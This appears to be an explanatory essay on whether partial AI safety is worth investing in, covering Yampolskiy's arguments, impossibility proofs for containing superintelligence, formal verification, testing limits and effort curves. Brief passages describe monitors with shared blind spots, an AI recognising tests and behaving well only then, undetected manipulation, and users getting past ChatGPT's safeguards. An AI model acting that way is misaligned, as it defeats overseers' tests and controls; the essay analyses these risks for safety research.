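# Partial safety: whether to invest in reducing a risk that cannot be removed

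## The claim that partial safety is better than none

Partial safety means lowering a risk without removing it. Most engineering works this way. Cars, dams, medicines and nuclear reactors all go into use with some remaining chance of serious harm, and the people responsible decide how much money and delay a further reduction is worth. The decision is harder with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers argue that no one will ever be able to guarantee that the most capable systems are safe, and because a bad enough failure would leave no survivors to learn from it. If these researchers are right, whoever is responsible for such a system has to judge whether making it somewhat safer is worth the money and delay.

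A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Many writers separate alignment from control. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, treats control as the question of whether humans could contain or deactivate a system that surpasses them. Safety work can aim at either alignment or control.

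Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is among the most pessimistic researchers on control. He thinks humans cannot permanently control a superintelligence but should still try. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Taylor & Francis' 2024 announcement of his book on the subject, he allows that AI may never be 100% safe but says people can make it "safer in proportion to our efforts", which is "a lot better than doing nothing". He had already used that sentence in a preprint, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), to argue for putting more people and money into safety research.

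### Terms, with a seat belt as the example

According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, a seat belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of fatal injury by 45% and of moderate to critical injury by 50%. It does not make driving safe. The US government's Traffic Safety Marketing site reports that 47% of the car occupants killed in 2024 were not wearing a belt, which means that about half of those killed were wearing one.

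In an invented example, a million front-seat occupants who never buckle up suffer 10,000 deaths and 50,000 moderate to critical injuries over some period. If they all buckled up, and the percentages above held, they would suffer 5,500 deaths and 25,000 injuries. Those deaths and injuries are the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safety measures actually taken.

Airbags, lower speed limits and sober drivers would each remove a little more of that residual risk. Even if society took every measure it could think of, short of giving up cars, a few people would still die in crashes that no measure could have prevented or made survivable. Those deaths represent the irreducible risk. The two are easy to confuse. Anyone with crash records can estimate the residual risk, but a claim about irreducible risk needs an argument as well as data, because it covers measures nobody has tried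 yet.

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible harms. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, combines the same two quantities in its definition of risk. If an injury counts as a tenth of a death, the expected loss for the million occupants is equivalent to 15,000 deaths without belts (10,000 from deaths plus 5,000 from injuries) and 8,000 with them (5,500 plus 2,500).

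The belt therefore saves 7,000, but only relative to a baseline, which is what would happen without the safety measure. Here that means the same people making the same trips unbelted. Real estimates depend on a baseline too. *Seat belts*, a page by the American insurers' institute IIHS, cites an NHTSA estimate that belts saved 20,443 lives in 2019, compared with a year of beltless traffic that nobody observed. Someone who compares the belted trip with staying at home gets a different answer, since the expected loss from crashes on a trip not taken is zero. Both comparisons are sound, but the first is useful to a person who is going to drive and is deciding whether to buckle up, while the second bears on whether to drive at all.

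### What Yampolskiy's sentence asserts

In one sentence, Yampolskiy claims that complete safety is out of reach, that effort reduces the risk proportionally, and that the result is better than doing nothing. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

If complete safety is out of reach, the irreducible risk is above zero. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The system would have to work on the first try and keep working for a century or more while it modified itself and hostile people tampered with it. He also points out that humanity, unlike a stolen credit card, cannot be replaced.

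In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to break this interview into its premises and compare them with those of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the danger manageable. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to decide, because evidence can bear on such questions.

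The size of the irreducible risk matters as much as its existence. Fridman introduces Yampolskiy as putting the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity at 99.99% or higher. If nearly all of that risk were irreducible, safety work could reduce it very little. Yampolskiy has since discouraged reading the figure literally. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), recorded on 1 September 2026, he explained that it just expresses his view that controlled superintelligence is impossible, and that the individual nines are not measurements. A decision-maker first has to find out how much of the risk nobody can remove. Impossibility proofs from mathematics and computer science are part of the evidence.

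Taken strictly, the claim about proportion means that each additional unit of effort removes the same amount of risk. Suppose a project starts with a 20% chance of catastrophe and every billion dollars of safety work reduces it by four percentage points. Five billion dollars would then remove the risk entirely, which Yampolskiy has just ruled out. So strict proportion must fail at some point before the risk reaches zero.

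He does not seem to believe that safety increases in strict proportion to spending. He tells Lex Fridman that a safety organisation with ten times the money would not produce ten times the safety, and that exponentially more resources bring formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, closer to 100% without ever getting there. He even doubts that pure safety research exists. For instance, if researchers learned to explain a system's workings fully, the system could use the same explanation to improve itself. If so, some work presented as safety research might raise the risk. Testing the claim that partial safety is better than none means plotting how steeply the remaining risk falls as effort increases, then adding up that risk over time, because a small risk taken repeatedly can become a large one.

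The other two claims do not establish that partial safety is better than none. Safety work costs money that could do good elsewhere. It may lead people to build or use a system they would otherwise have left alone, and it may postpone a failure until more people depend on the system. A decision-maker can test the claim by comparing partial safety with the alternatives, then asking whether delay makes the eventual failure worse and whether people's reactions cancel the gain. Even if partial safety passes these tests, Yampolskiy's sentence does not establish how much to spend on it or whether to accept the risk that remains.

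### "No such thing as partial safety"

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) appears to take the opposite view. Yampolskiy reasons that AI's impact, good or bad, grows with its capability, and that people already expect machines to make fewer mistakes than a human doing the same job. He concludes that people will not tolerate partial safety in very capable systems, and writes that for potential existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety".

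He did not change his mind between 2022 and 2024. In the conclusions of the 2022 paper, he wrote the sentence about making AI safer in proportion to effort and urged the AI community to minimise the risk while maximising the benefit.

In an article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Yampolskiy uses expected loss to argue that even a low chance of existential catastrophe matters enormously, because everyone alive would bear it. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations. Cutting the chance to 0.9% would save eight million of them in expectation. By this arithmetic, partial safety against extinction exists and is worth a great deal. This conflicts sharply with the claim that there is no such thing as partial safety, which can be true only if nobody can make that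 cut or it has no value.

The two statements can be reconciled if Yampolskiy means only that partial safety is not enough. In the introduction to the 2022 paper, he writes that safer AI is the best anyone can hope for, but that it is "not a sufficient level of safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, similarly argues that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to aim for zero, which is unachievable. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* (2023), he said both that safety grows with the resources people put in and that anything under 100% is still unacceptable for a superintelligent machine. On this reading, partial safety would be better than none but would not justify building such a machine.

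Alternatively, the two statements may be about different systems. The 2022 paper concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, while Yampolskiy grants that programmers can fully verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. More effort might make ordinary AI proportionally safer but fail in the worst case. His encouraging sentence would then be of little help with the systems that worry him most.

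The most literal reading is that control of a superintelligence is all or nothing, so that a half-controlled one is as dangerous as an uncontrolled one. He writes in the same paper that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases, which is close to this view but not the same. In 2026, when the host of The Great Simplification suggested to him that "safer" is like "half pregnant", he gave another answer: "It buys you time." Extra time is useful if people use it well, but it is a different benefit from a lower chance of ever failing.

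The passages about sufficiency fit the first of these readings, though "no such thing" is a strong way to say "not enough". The choice of reading affects whether a company that is going to build regardless should invest in partial safety. It should if partial safety lowers the chance of extinction but falls short of an acceptable standard, but it would be wasting its money if the chance stayed the same.

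### Four options

"Doing nothing" can mean going ahead with no safety work or not going ahead at all, a difference the seat belt example makes plain. Yampolskiy compares partial safety with the first. In the 2024 announcement, Taylor & Francis also report his view that nobody should develop AI without proof that it can be controlled, and that partial controls would not be enough. His book, as quoted by Courthouse News, describes the prospect as a "high-risk, negative-reward situation", which gives little support for going ahead, even carefully.

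He tells Lex Fridman that any work in the direction of safety seems a good idea at present "because we are not slowing down". He is comparing partial safety with continued development without it, and would prefer that development had never started.

Someone responsible for a dangerous system therefore has four options:

1. Proceed without safety work. The developer builds the system and runs the whole risk. This is the "nothing" that partial safety is supposed to beat.
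2. Proceed with partial safety. The developer builds the system, spends something on lowering the risk, and lives with the residual risk.
3. Wait. The developer holds off until a date passes or, better in Yampolskiy's view, until people have specific abilities, such as explaining, predicting and controlling what the system does.
4. Do not build. The developer gives up the system for good, along with whatever benefits it would have brought.

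Waiting to build can turn into not building. In 2024 Yampolskiy favoured a pause tied to safety capabilities, and accepted that it would become a permanent ban if those capabilities proved impossible. By September 2026 he was telling The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that the ban must be permanent. He wants to ban general superintelligence but keep narrow tools, such as a model that only folds proteins, and he expects these tools to deliver most of the economic and medical benefits. A government could follow him by choosing "do not build" for general superintelligence and "proceed with partial safety" for narrow tools.

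The effect of each option also depends on who is choosing. Yampolskiy accepts the reasoning of company leaders who believe that if they stopped alone, others would take their place, and he wants the United States and China to press all the leading laboratories to stop together. When a single company decides not to build, most of the danger from its competitors remains, so the company should include that danger in the baseline for judging its own safety work. Governments that could enforce a joint halt would have a different baseline, and they might find the same safety work much less attractive than stopping.

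## Finding out how much risk cannot be removed

Nobody can directly measure the irreducible risk of an AI system. People can see only that the system has no guarantee of safety, which can happen for three different reasons. A guarantee may be logically impossible, it may be possible in principle but nobody knows how to produce it, or the system may already be very safe but there is too little evidence to show it.

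How a developer should spend its money depends on why it has no guarantee. If a guarantee is logically impossible, the developer should stop paying people to look for one, though other work may still lower the risk. If one might be possible but nobody has found it yet, research may help. If the problem is too little evidence, the developer may need more tests or a design that is easier to check, and the irreducible risk could be close to zero.

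The word "impossible" hides these differences. Yampolskiy is looking for a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent pessimist about AI, who noticed that he had always used the word to mean "I can't see any way to do that" and never to mean that such a proof existed.

### The undecidability argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offers a proof based on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can do this.

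If a program D could always determine whether a program stops on a given input, someone could use it to write another program, G. G would take the code of any program and use D to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. G would then run forever if D's answer was "stops", and stop if D's answer was "runs forever". If G were given its own code, either answer from D would be wrong, so no program like D can exist.

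Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose someone has written a program called Harm. Given any program and its input, Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running that program would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm. It runs T on I in isolation. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out an action that harms humans.
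3. HaltHarm harms humans if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem.
5. No program can solve the halting problem, so nobody can write Harm.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that it could simulate any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms humans. They define containment as blocking the system whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. That requires a program like Harm, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

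The proof about Harm is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. As Yampolskiy notes in *On Controllability of AI*, it applies only to arbitrary programs. Harm has to be right about every possible program, whereas a developer needs to be right about one. The halting problem has no general solution, yet a program that prints "hello" and ends will clearly stop. The proof also leaves room for a checker that never passes a harmful program but sometimes rejects safe ones. A checker that rejects everything meets that description and is useless, but a better one might reject only some of the safe programs.

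Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that programmers can formally verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling. They deny that this helps with superintelligence, which would use a language able to express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The language matters less than the input, because a programmer could write Yampolskiy's verifiable tic-tac-toe program in the same language. If a system runs whatever program it receives and acts on the result, nobody can predict all its actions in general. But a system can also run a program in isolation, without connecting the result to anything outside. How far designers could limit what a useful superintelligence can do without limiting what it can compute is an open engineering question.

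### Replies that use the gap

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but reply that it concerns arbitrary AI systems. They want developers to build systems from operations with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple calculations, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle obtain a guarantee by checking the output for each of the 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs. In practice there are too many to check, since even a 300-bit input, about 37 characters of plain text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

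Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding method. A separate program, the judge, inspects each output before it leaves the system and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless stock answer. Nobody has to understand the network, because only approved outputs get out. The hard part is writing a judge that captures what people actually want, which they do not claim to have solved. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when an agent calls a model repeatedly in a loop, because the loop may never end and the judge has approved only single outputs. A hard limit on the number of steps ensures that the system stops, but a series of individually acceptable steps can still add up to something unacceptable.

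If a system rewrites itself, a certificate of its safety may not hold after the next change. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that exhaustive search can certify one fixed, finite system, but proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every self-modifying system whether its next change will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

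That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which is again about all systems at once. Suppose a developer fixes the judge permanently and lets the network behind it rewrite itself. The network's behaviour keeps changing, but every output still has to pass the judge. Keeping a very capable system from tampering with the judge may be extremely hard, but no theorem here proves it impossible. Gumbau Mezquita treats such shields as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness, and a developer might gladly make that sacrifice.

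Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads a program and may let it run only if it will never perform some forbidden action. Watching the program run can confirm a violation, but it cannot clear every safe program. One of his examples searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation, but the program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem when he wrote, is true.

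A gatekeeper can still keep a checkable list of programs that contains nothing forbidden. For example, the eBPF verifier, which screens extensions to the core of an operating system, admits only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones too. In Pérez-Acle's exhaustive study of very small machines, the simplest such list included 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

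He also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. But when he wrote programs to defeat a given checker, they got past every checker that did not simulate them for the whole time allowed. How well checking works on an AI system therefore depends a lot on whether the system is more like a random program or one written to defeat its checker. A system with its own aims and a good understanding of its overseers would be closer to the second kind, so the results for random programs give little reassurance about it.

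None of these theorems gives a probability of harm, as Pérez-Acle stresses about his own. They rule out a universal checker that is never wrong. A claim that a particular system has a large irreducible risk needs a separate argument about that system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to produce guarantees for systems designed to have them. Their approach has three components:

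- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier checks that the risk from each order stays below a set limit.

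A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, describes a small demonstration in which his group trained a neural network to add numbers and used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into ordinary code. The group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data.

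Unlike addition, harm has no exact definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about borderline cases, and that whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A developer can substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing harm.

The main criticism concerns the world model, because a proof covers only what the model contains. For example, a proof that a DNA synthesiser will never make any pathogen on a list does not cover a pathogen missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs about the software did not cover.

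Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one formal verification proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Dickson (2024), an advocate of provable safety agreed with most of the specific points but expected AI to become much more mathematically sophisticated within a decade. Better mathematics makes proofs easier to produce, but it does not supply the missing biological rules and data.

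Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate much of this and answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. A guarantee over a long period therefore needs an extremely accurate model.

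They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a system can do damage with a model good enough for one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every route to harm. Their best answer is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where other people can challenge them.

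Much narrower guarantees are easier to achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that provably nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips with a remote off switch that provably works. Each would remove part of the risk without requiring a mathematical definition of harm.

### The rule of three

Where developers have no proof, they rely on tests. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, independently at each use. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

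(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the system a million times a day, the result is compatible with up to 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these trials can't show whether it is. A tester would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day. A single failure among the original 10,000 would raise the bound to about 0.047%, or roughly 470 failures a day.

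Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That conclusion is quite uncertain, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

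The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make the old test miles weaker evidence about safety in the new traffic. With AI, trials and real use can differ even more. OpenAI and its testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Those users were looking for failures, so their requests were far from a random sample. A system that could recognise a test and behave well only during tests would make the calculation invalid, however many trials it passed.

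### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Software engineers ran into this limit long before modern AI. Some aircraft systems must average less than one failure per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such requirements prompted their original work on the subject. By the rule of three, showing such a rate takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one machine or 342 years for a thousand machines running side by side.

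Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem in a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Statistical models that predict how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs did not solve it. Running several separately written versions of a program together did not help either, because the calculation of their combined reliability assumes that the versions fail independently.

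The assumption that failures are independent also matters for AI systems with several layers of protection. If two monitors each miss one dangerous output in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If they have the same blind spots, perhaps because they learned from similar data, both could still miss one in a thousand. Showing the one-in-a-million rate by direct testing would take three million trials in which the monitors never both miss, as many as a single monitor would need to show the same rate.

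*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes achieving a very low failure rate from demonstrating it. Requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A system may therefore be as safe as its makers say even if no one can show it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

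Regulators have sometimes approved software that they could not fully verify. *Design for Validation* reports that the British Civil Aviation Authority did this, as its head of avionics admitted, when it certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on digital flight controls. The paper recommends designing systems so that their reliability does not depend on quantities nobody can measure accurately. Melo and colleagues apply a similar idea when they advise building AI from parts with proven properties.

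In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) judged that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software goes into operation. Once many copies are in use, their failure-free hours provide some of the missing evidence. Nobody can learn this way from an existential catastrophe. Developers can test for warning signs and smaller failures, but they then need an argument that links those to the catastrophe itself.

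### What a decision-maker can state

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a developer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03% per use. The statement should include its assumptions: that the trials resemble real use, that failures are independent, that the testers would have recognised a failure, and that the system behaves the same way when it is being tested. It should also list the events that would make the developer withdraw or recalculate the bound, such as a new version of the model, access to new tools, a different group of users or a successful attack. Newer AI models are becoming harder to monitor, so a bound can stop being valid even if the developer's methods stay the same.

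A bound that comes from a proof assumes a world model and a specification. If the developer discovers something that the model left out, they should withdraw the bound. When nobody can test for a catastrophe, the bound on its risk may rest mainly on expert judgement, and the developer should say so.

The irreducible risk is part of the residual risk, so an upper bound on the residual risk is also an upper bound on the irreducible risk. The impossibility theorems do not establish a minimum above zero for any particular system. In the example, the irreducible risk could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.03% per use. A decision-maker who assumes it is zero will overestimate what further safety work can achieve if the true figure is higher, and one who assumes it is 0.03% may give up on work that would have succeeded. It is better to check whether the decision is the same at both ends of the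 range.

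## Estimating how far risk falls with effort

A developer has to decide whether another billion dollars of safety work is worth the money, even without knowing how much of the risk is irreducible. That depends on the effort curve, the relation between safety effort and remaining risk. Yampolskiy's phrase "in proportion to our efforts", taken strictly, would make the curve a straight line. It could have other shapes, and under some of them a modest effort would reduce the risk by much more than it would on a straight line, or not at all.

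### Four possible curves

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of catastrophe if nobody does any safety work, and no amount of effort can remove two of those 20 percentage points. The other 18 points are the removable risk. Let E be the effort in billions of dollars and R the remaining risk in per cent.

- On a straight line, every billion removes the same amount of risk. If that amount is one percentage point, R = 20 − E, until the risk reaches 2%.
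- With diminishing returns, each billion removes less than the one before. For example, each billion might remove a fifth of the removable risk that is still left, so that R = 2 + 18 × 0.8<sup>E</sup>. The economist Charles Jones uses an exponential curve like this one to work out how much to spend on AI safety.
- With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort removes about the same amount. If that amount is four points, R = 20 − 4 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + E), until the risk reaches 2%. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who has studied how to set priorities among research problems, proposed logarithmic returns as a rule of thumb for research.
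- With a threshold, effort achieves nothing until it reaches a certain level, and then it removes all the removable risk at once. If the threshold is $10 billion, R is 20 below it and 2 above it.

| Effort | Straight line | Diminishing returns | Logarithmic returns | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $1 billion | 19% | 16.4% | 16% | 20% |
| $3 billion | 17% | 11.2% | 12% | 20% |
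| $7 billion | 13% | 5.8% | 8% | 20% |
| $15 billion | 5% | 2.6% | 4% | 2% |

The first billion removes about four points if returns are diminishing or logarithmic, one point on the straight line, and nothing if there is a threshold. Raising spending from $7 billion to $15 billion reverses the order, removing 18 points with the threshold, eight on the straight line, four with logarithmic returns and about three with diminishing returns.

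Telling the curves apart would require measuring the risk at several widely spaced levels of effort. After $1 billion, the risk is 16.4% with diminishing returns and 16% with logarithmic returns, and no realistic estimate of catastrophic risk is precise enough to distinguish the two.

Aviation has a long enough record to show how risk falls over time. Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives the current rate as about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights, and reports that deaths per passenger-kilometre fell roughly a hundredfold in 50 years. A steady decline of that size is about 9% a year, which resembles the curve for diminishing returns if years stand in for effort. But investigators could count crashes and learn from each one. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, uses aviation partly as a warning, because AI developers do not have 50 years and cannot track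 safety with a single measure comparable to whether a plane landed.

A threshold is harder to detect, because the risk stays the same until effort crosses it. Ten years without improvement could mean that the threshold is just ahead or that the work will never succeed. Evidence has to come from other sources, such as knowledge of how the system fails or tests of whether safety measures that worked on weaker systems still work on stronger ones.

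### The case for a threshold

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No". They accept that an AI system could have some tolerance for error and still lead to an excellent future if its makers knew what they were doing. But they expect partial alignment to end in catastrophe, because a system that behaves well 95% of the time today may do so for reasons that offer no protection later.

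Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first systems so powerful that a failure would be final. Researchers can learn a lot about the weak systems, but these differ from the powerful ones in many critical ways, and researchers would have to deal with all the differences in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be very hard even in a mature field, and they compare today's field to alchemy. Slow progress would not solve the problem, because people would still eventually have to build the first system whose failure would be final.

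For example, developers might train a weak system not to manipulate people by penalising every manipulative answer they notice. A much more capable system could find ways to manipulate people that nobody recognises, so the training would never have penalised them. If this led to a catastrophe, nobody could correct the training afterwards. On this view, most safety work makes weak systems behave better but barely reduces the danger from strong ones until people understand AI well enough to build in real tolerance for error.

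The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a physical example of a threshold. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. After a very cold night, one joint failed to seal, hot gas escaped, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. A seal that holds back most of the gas does not prevent most of the damage. If aligning a superintelligence is like sealing that joint, a system that is 80% aligned could be as deadly as one that is not aligned at all.

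### The case for gradual returns

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that every improvement helps, comparing imperfect safety measures to a mosquito net with holes, which can still help prevent malaria. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He thought aligning systems of roughly human ability could turn out to be easy or extremely hard. If it is easy, fairly simple measures might be enough, such as using some AI systems to look for faults in others and trying hard to provoke bad behaviour before release. Well-behaved systems could then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and help people guard against them.

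One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened. When he wrote, developers trained AI mainly to predict text and used little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He thought this approach made human-like, well-behaved systems more likely, but guessed that it would not last. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI laboratories have since "really started scaling" reinforcement learning that rewards results.

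Barak also expects gradual progress. He does not think a single insight will solve AI safety, and recommends many overlapping defences, as in computer security. For important uses, he wants developers to be able to reach as many "nines" of reliability as they need by investing more. Each extra nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means a tenth as many failures. He admits that nobody knows how to do this yet, so the relationship between effort and risk in his essay is one he hopes research will make possible.

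Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, and so expects lessons from today's models to still apply. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the differences to matter more than the similarities. Evidence about whether safety training carries over to new situations and more capable models bears directly on their disagreement.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Even an all-or-nothing failure can be more or less likely. On any given flight, Challenger's seals would either hold or fail, but they were more likely to fail in the cold, so waiting for a warmer day would have reduced the risk.

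The same is true when the threshold for effort is unknown. Suppose a project will succeed if its effort reaches some level T and fail otherwise. The chance of success with effort E is the probability that T is no higher than E. If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, an effort of 20 has a 20% chance of being enough and an effort of 30 has a 30% chance. Going from 20 to 30 adds ten percentage points, although the extra effort will either turn failure into success or leave the outcome unchanged.

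The gain depends on what the decision-maker believes about T. If T is certainly above 80, going from 20 to 30 units adds nothing by itself, but it can still be valuable if more effort follows. Suppose T is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 100, and other people will later add 60 units. The extra ten units then raise the final total from 80 to 90, and the project's chance of success from zero to 50%.

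Someone who is unsure of even the rough size of the problem might think T is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. If these beliefs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, each doubling of effort within that range adds about 15 percentage points to the chance that effort reaches T. This is one way to get Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, even if the problem has a sharp threshold.

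Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all this and reply that the threshold is almost certainly far beyond any effort people will make. If there is a 90% chance that T is above 100, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly from 0 to 100, raising effort from 20 to 30 adds only one percentage point to the chance of reaching the threshold. With everyone's life at stake, that point is still worth a great deal. The argument is then about how hard the problem probably is, rather than whether the outcome is all-or-nothing.

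In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) illustrates the question with a graph by Chris Olah, his colleague at the AI developer Anthropic. The graph shows three probability distributions over how hard AI safety might be. Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones, so he seems to expect much of the difficulty to come later.

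The calculation also assumes that every unit of effort counts towards the threshold. Yudkowsky has dismissed most alignment research as irrelevant to the hard part of the problem. If he is right, a laboratory could put in 30 units of effort and be no closer to the threshold. A developer should therefore ask how much work there is and which of it would still be useful with a much more capable system.

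Uncertainty about the threshold also resolves Yampolskiy's apparent contradiction. His denial of partial safety may be about the outcome, since humanity either survives or does not. His encouraging sentence may be about the probability of survival. If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, both statements are true, and the chance of success is proportional to effort.

This does not help someone who is certain that control is impossible, because then no finite effort is enough and the curve is flat. Yampolskiy is nearly that certain about superintelligence, so his encouraging sentence depends there on the small chance that he is wrong, or on the value of gaining time. It is reasonable to give that chance some weight, because the impossibility theorems do not rule out controlling any particular system.

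### Counting progress in log odds

Yudkowsky has proposed, half in earnest, that people who think humanity will probably not survive should measure their progress in log odds of survival. The odds are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction, p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. With base 2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one unit to the log odds, which Yudkowsky calls a bit.

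The same bit changes the probability by very different amounts:

- A 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. Doubling them to 2 to 99 raises the chance to about 2%.
- A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Doubling them to 2 to 1 raises the chance to about 67%.
- A 98% chance means odds of 49 to 1. Doubling them to 98 to 1 raises the chance to about 99%.

If each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log odds of survival, the chance of survival follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky thinks humanity is near the bottom, where a project can double the odds and the chance of survival still rounds to 0%. Log odds make it possible to compare projects there. Karnofsky thinks humanity may be on the steeper part.

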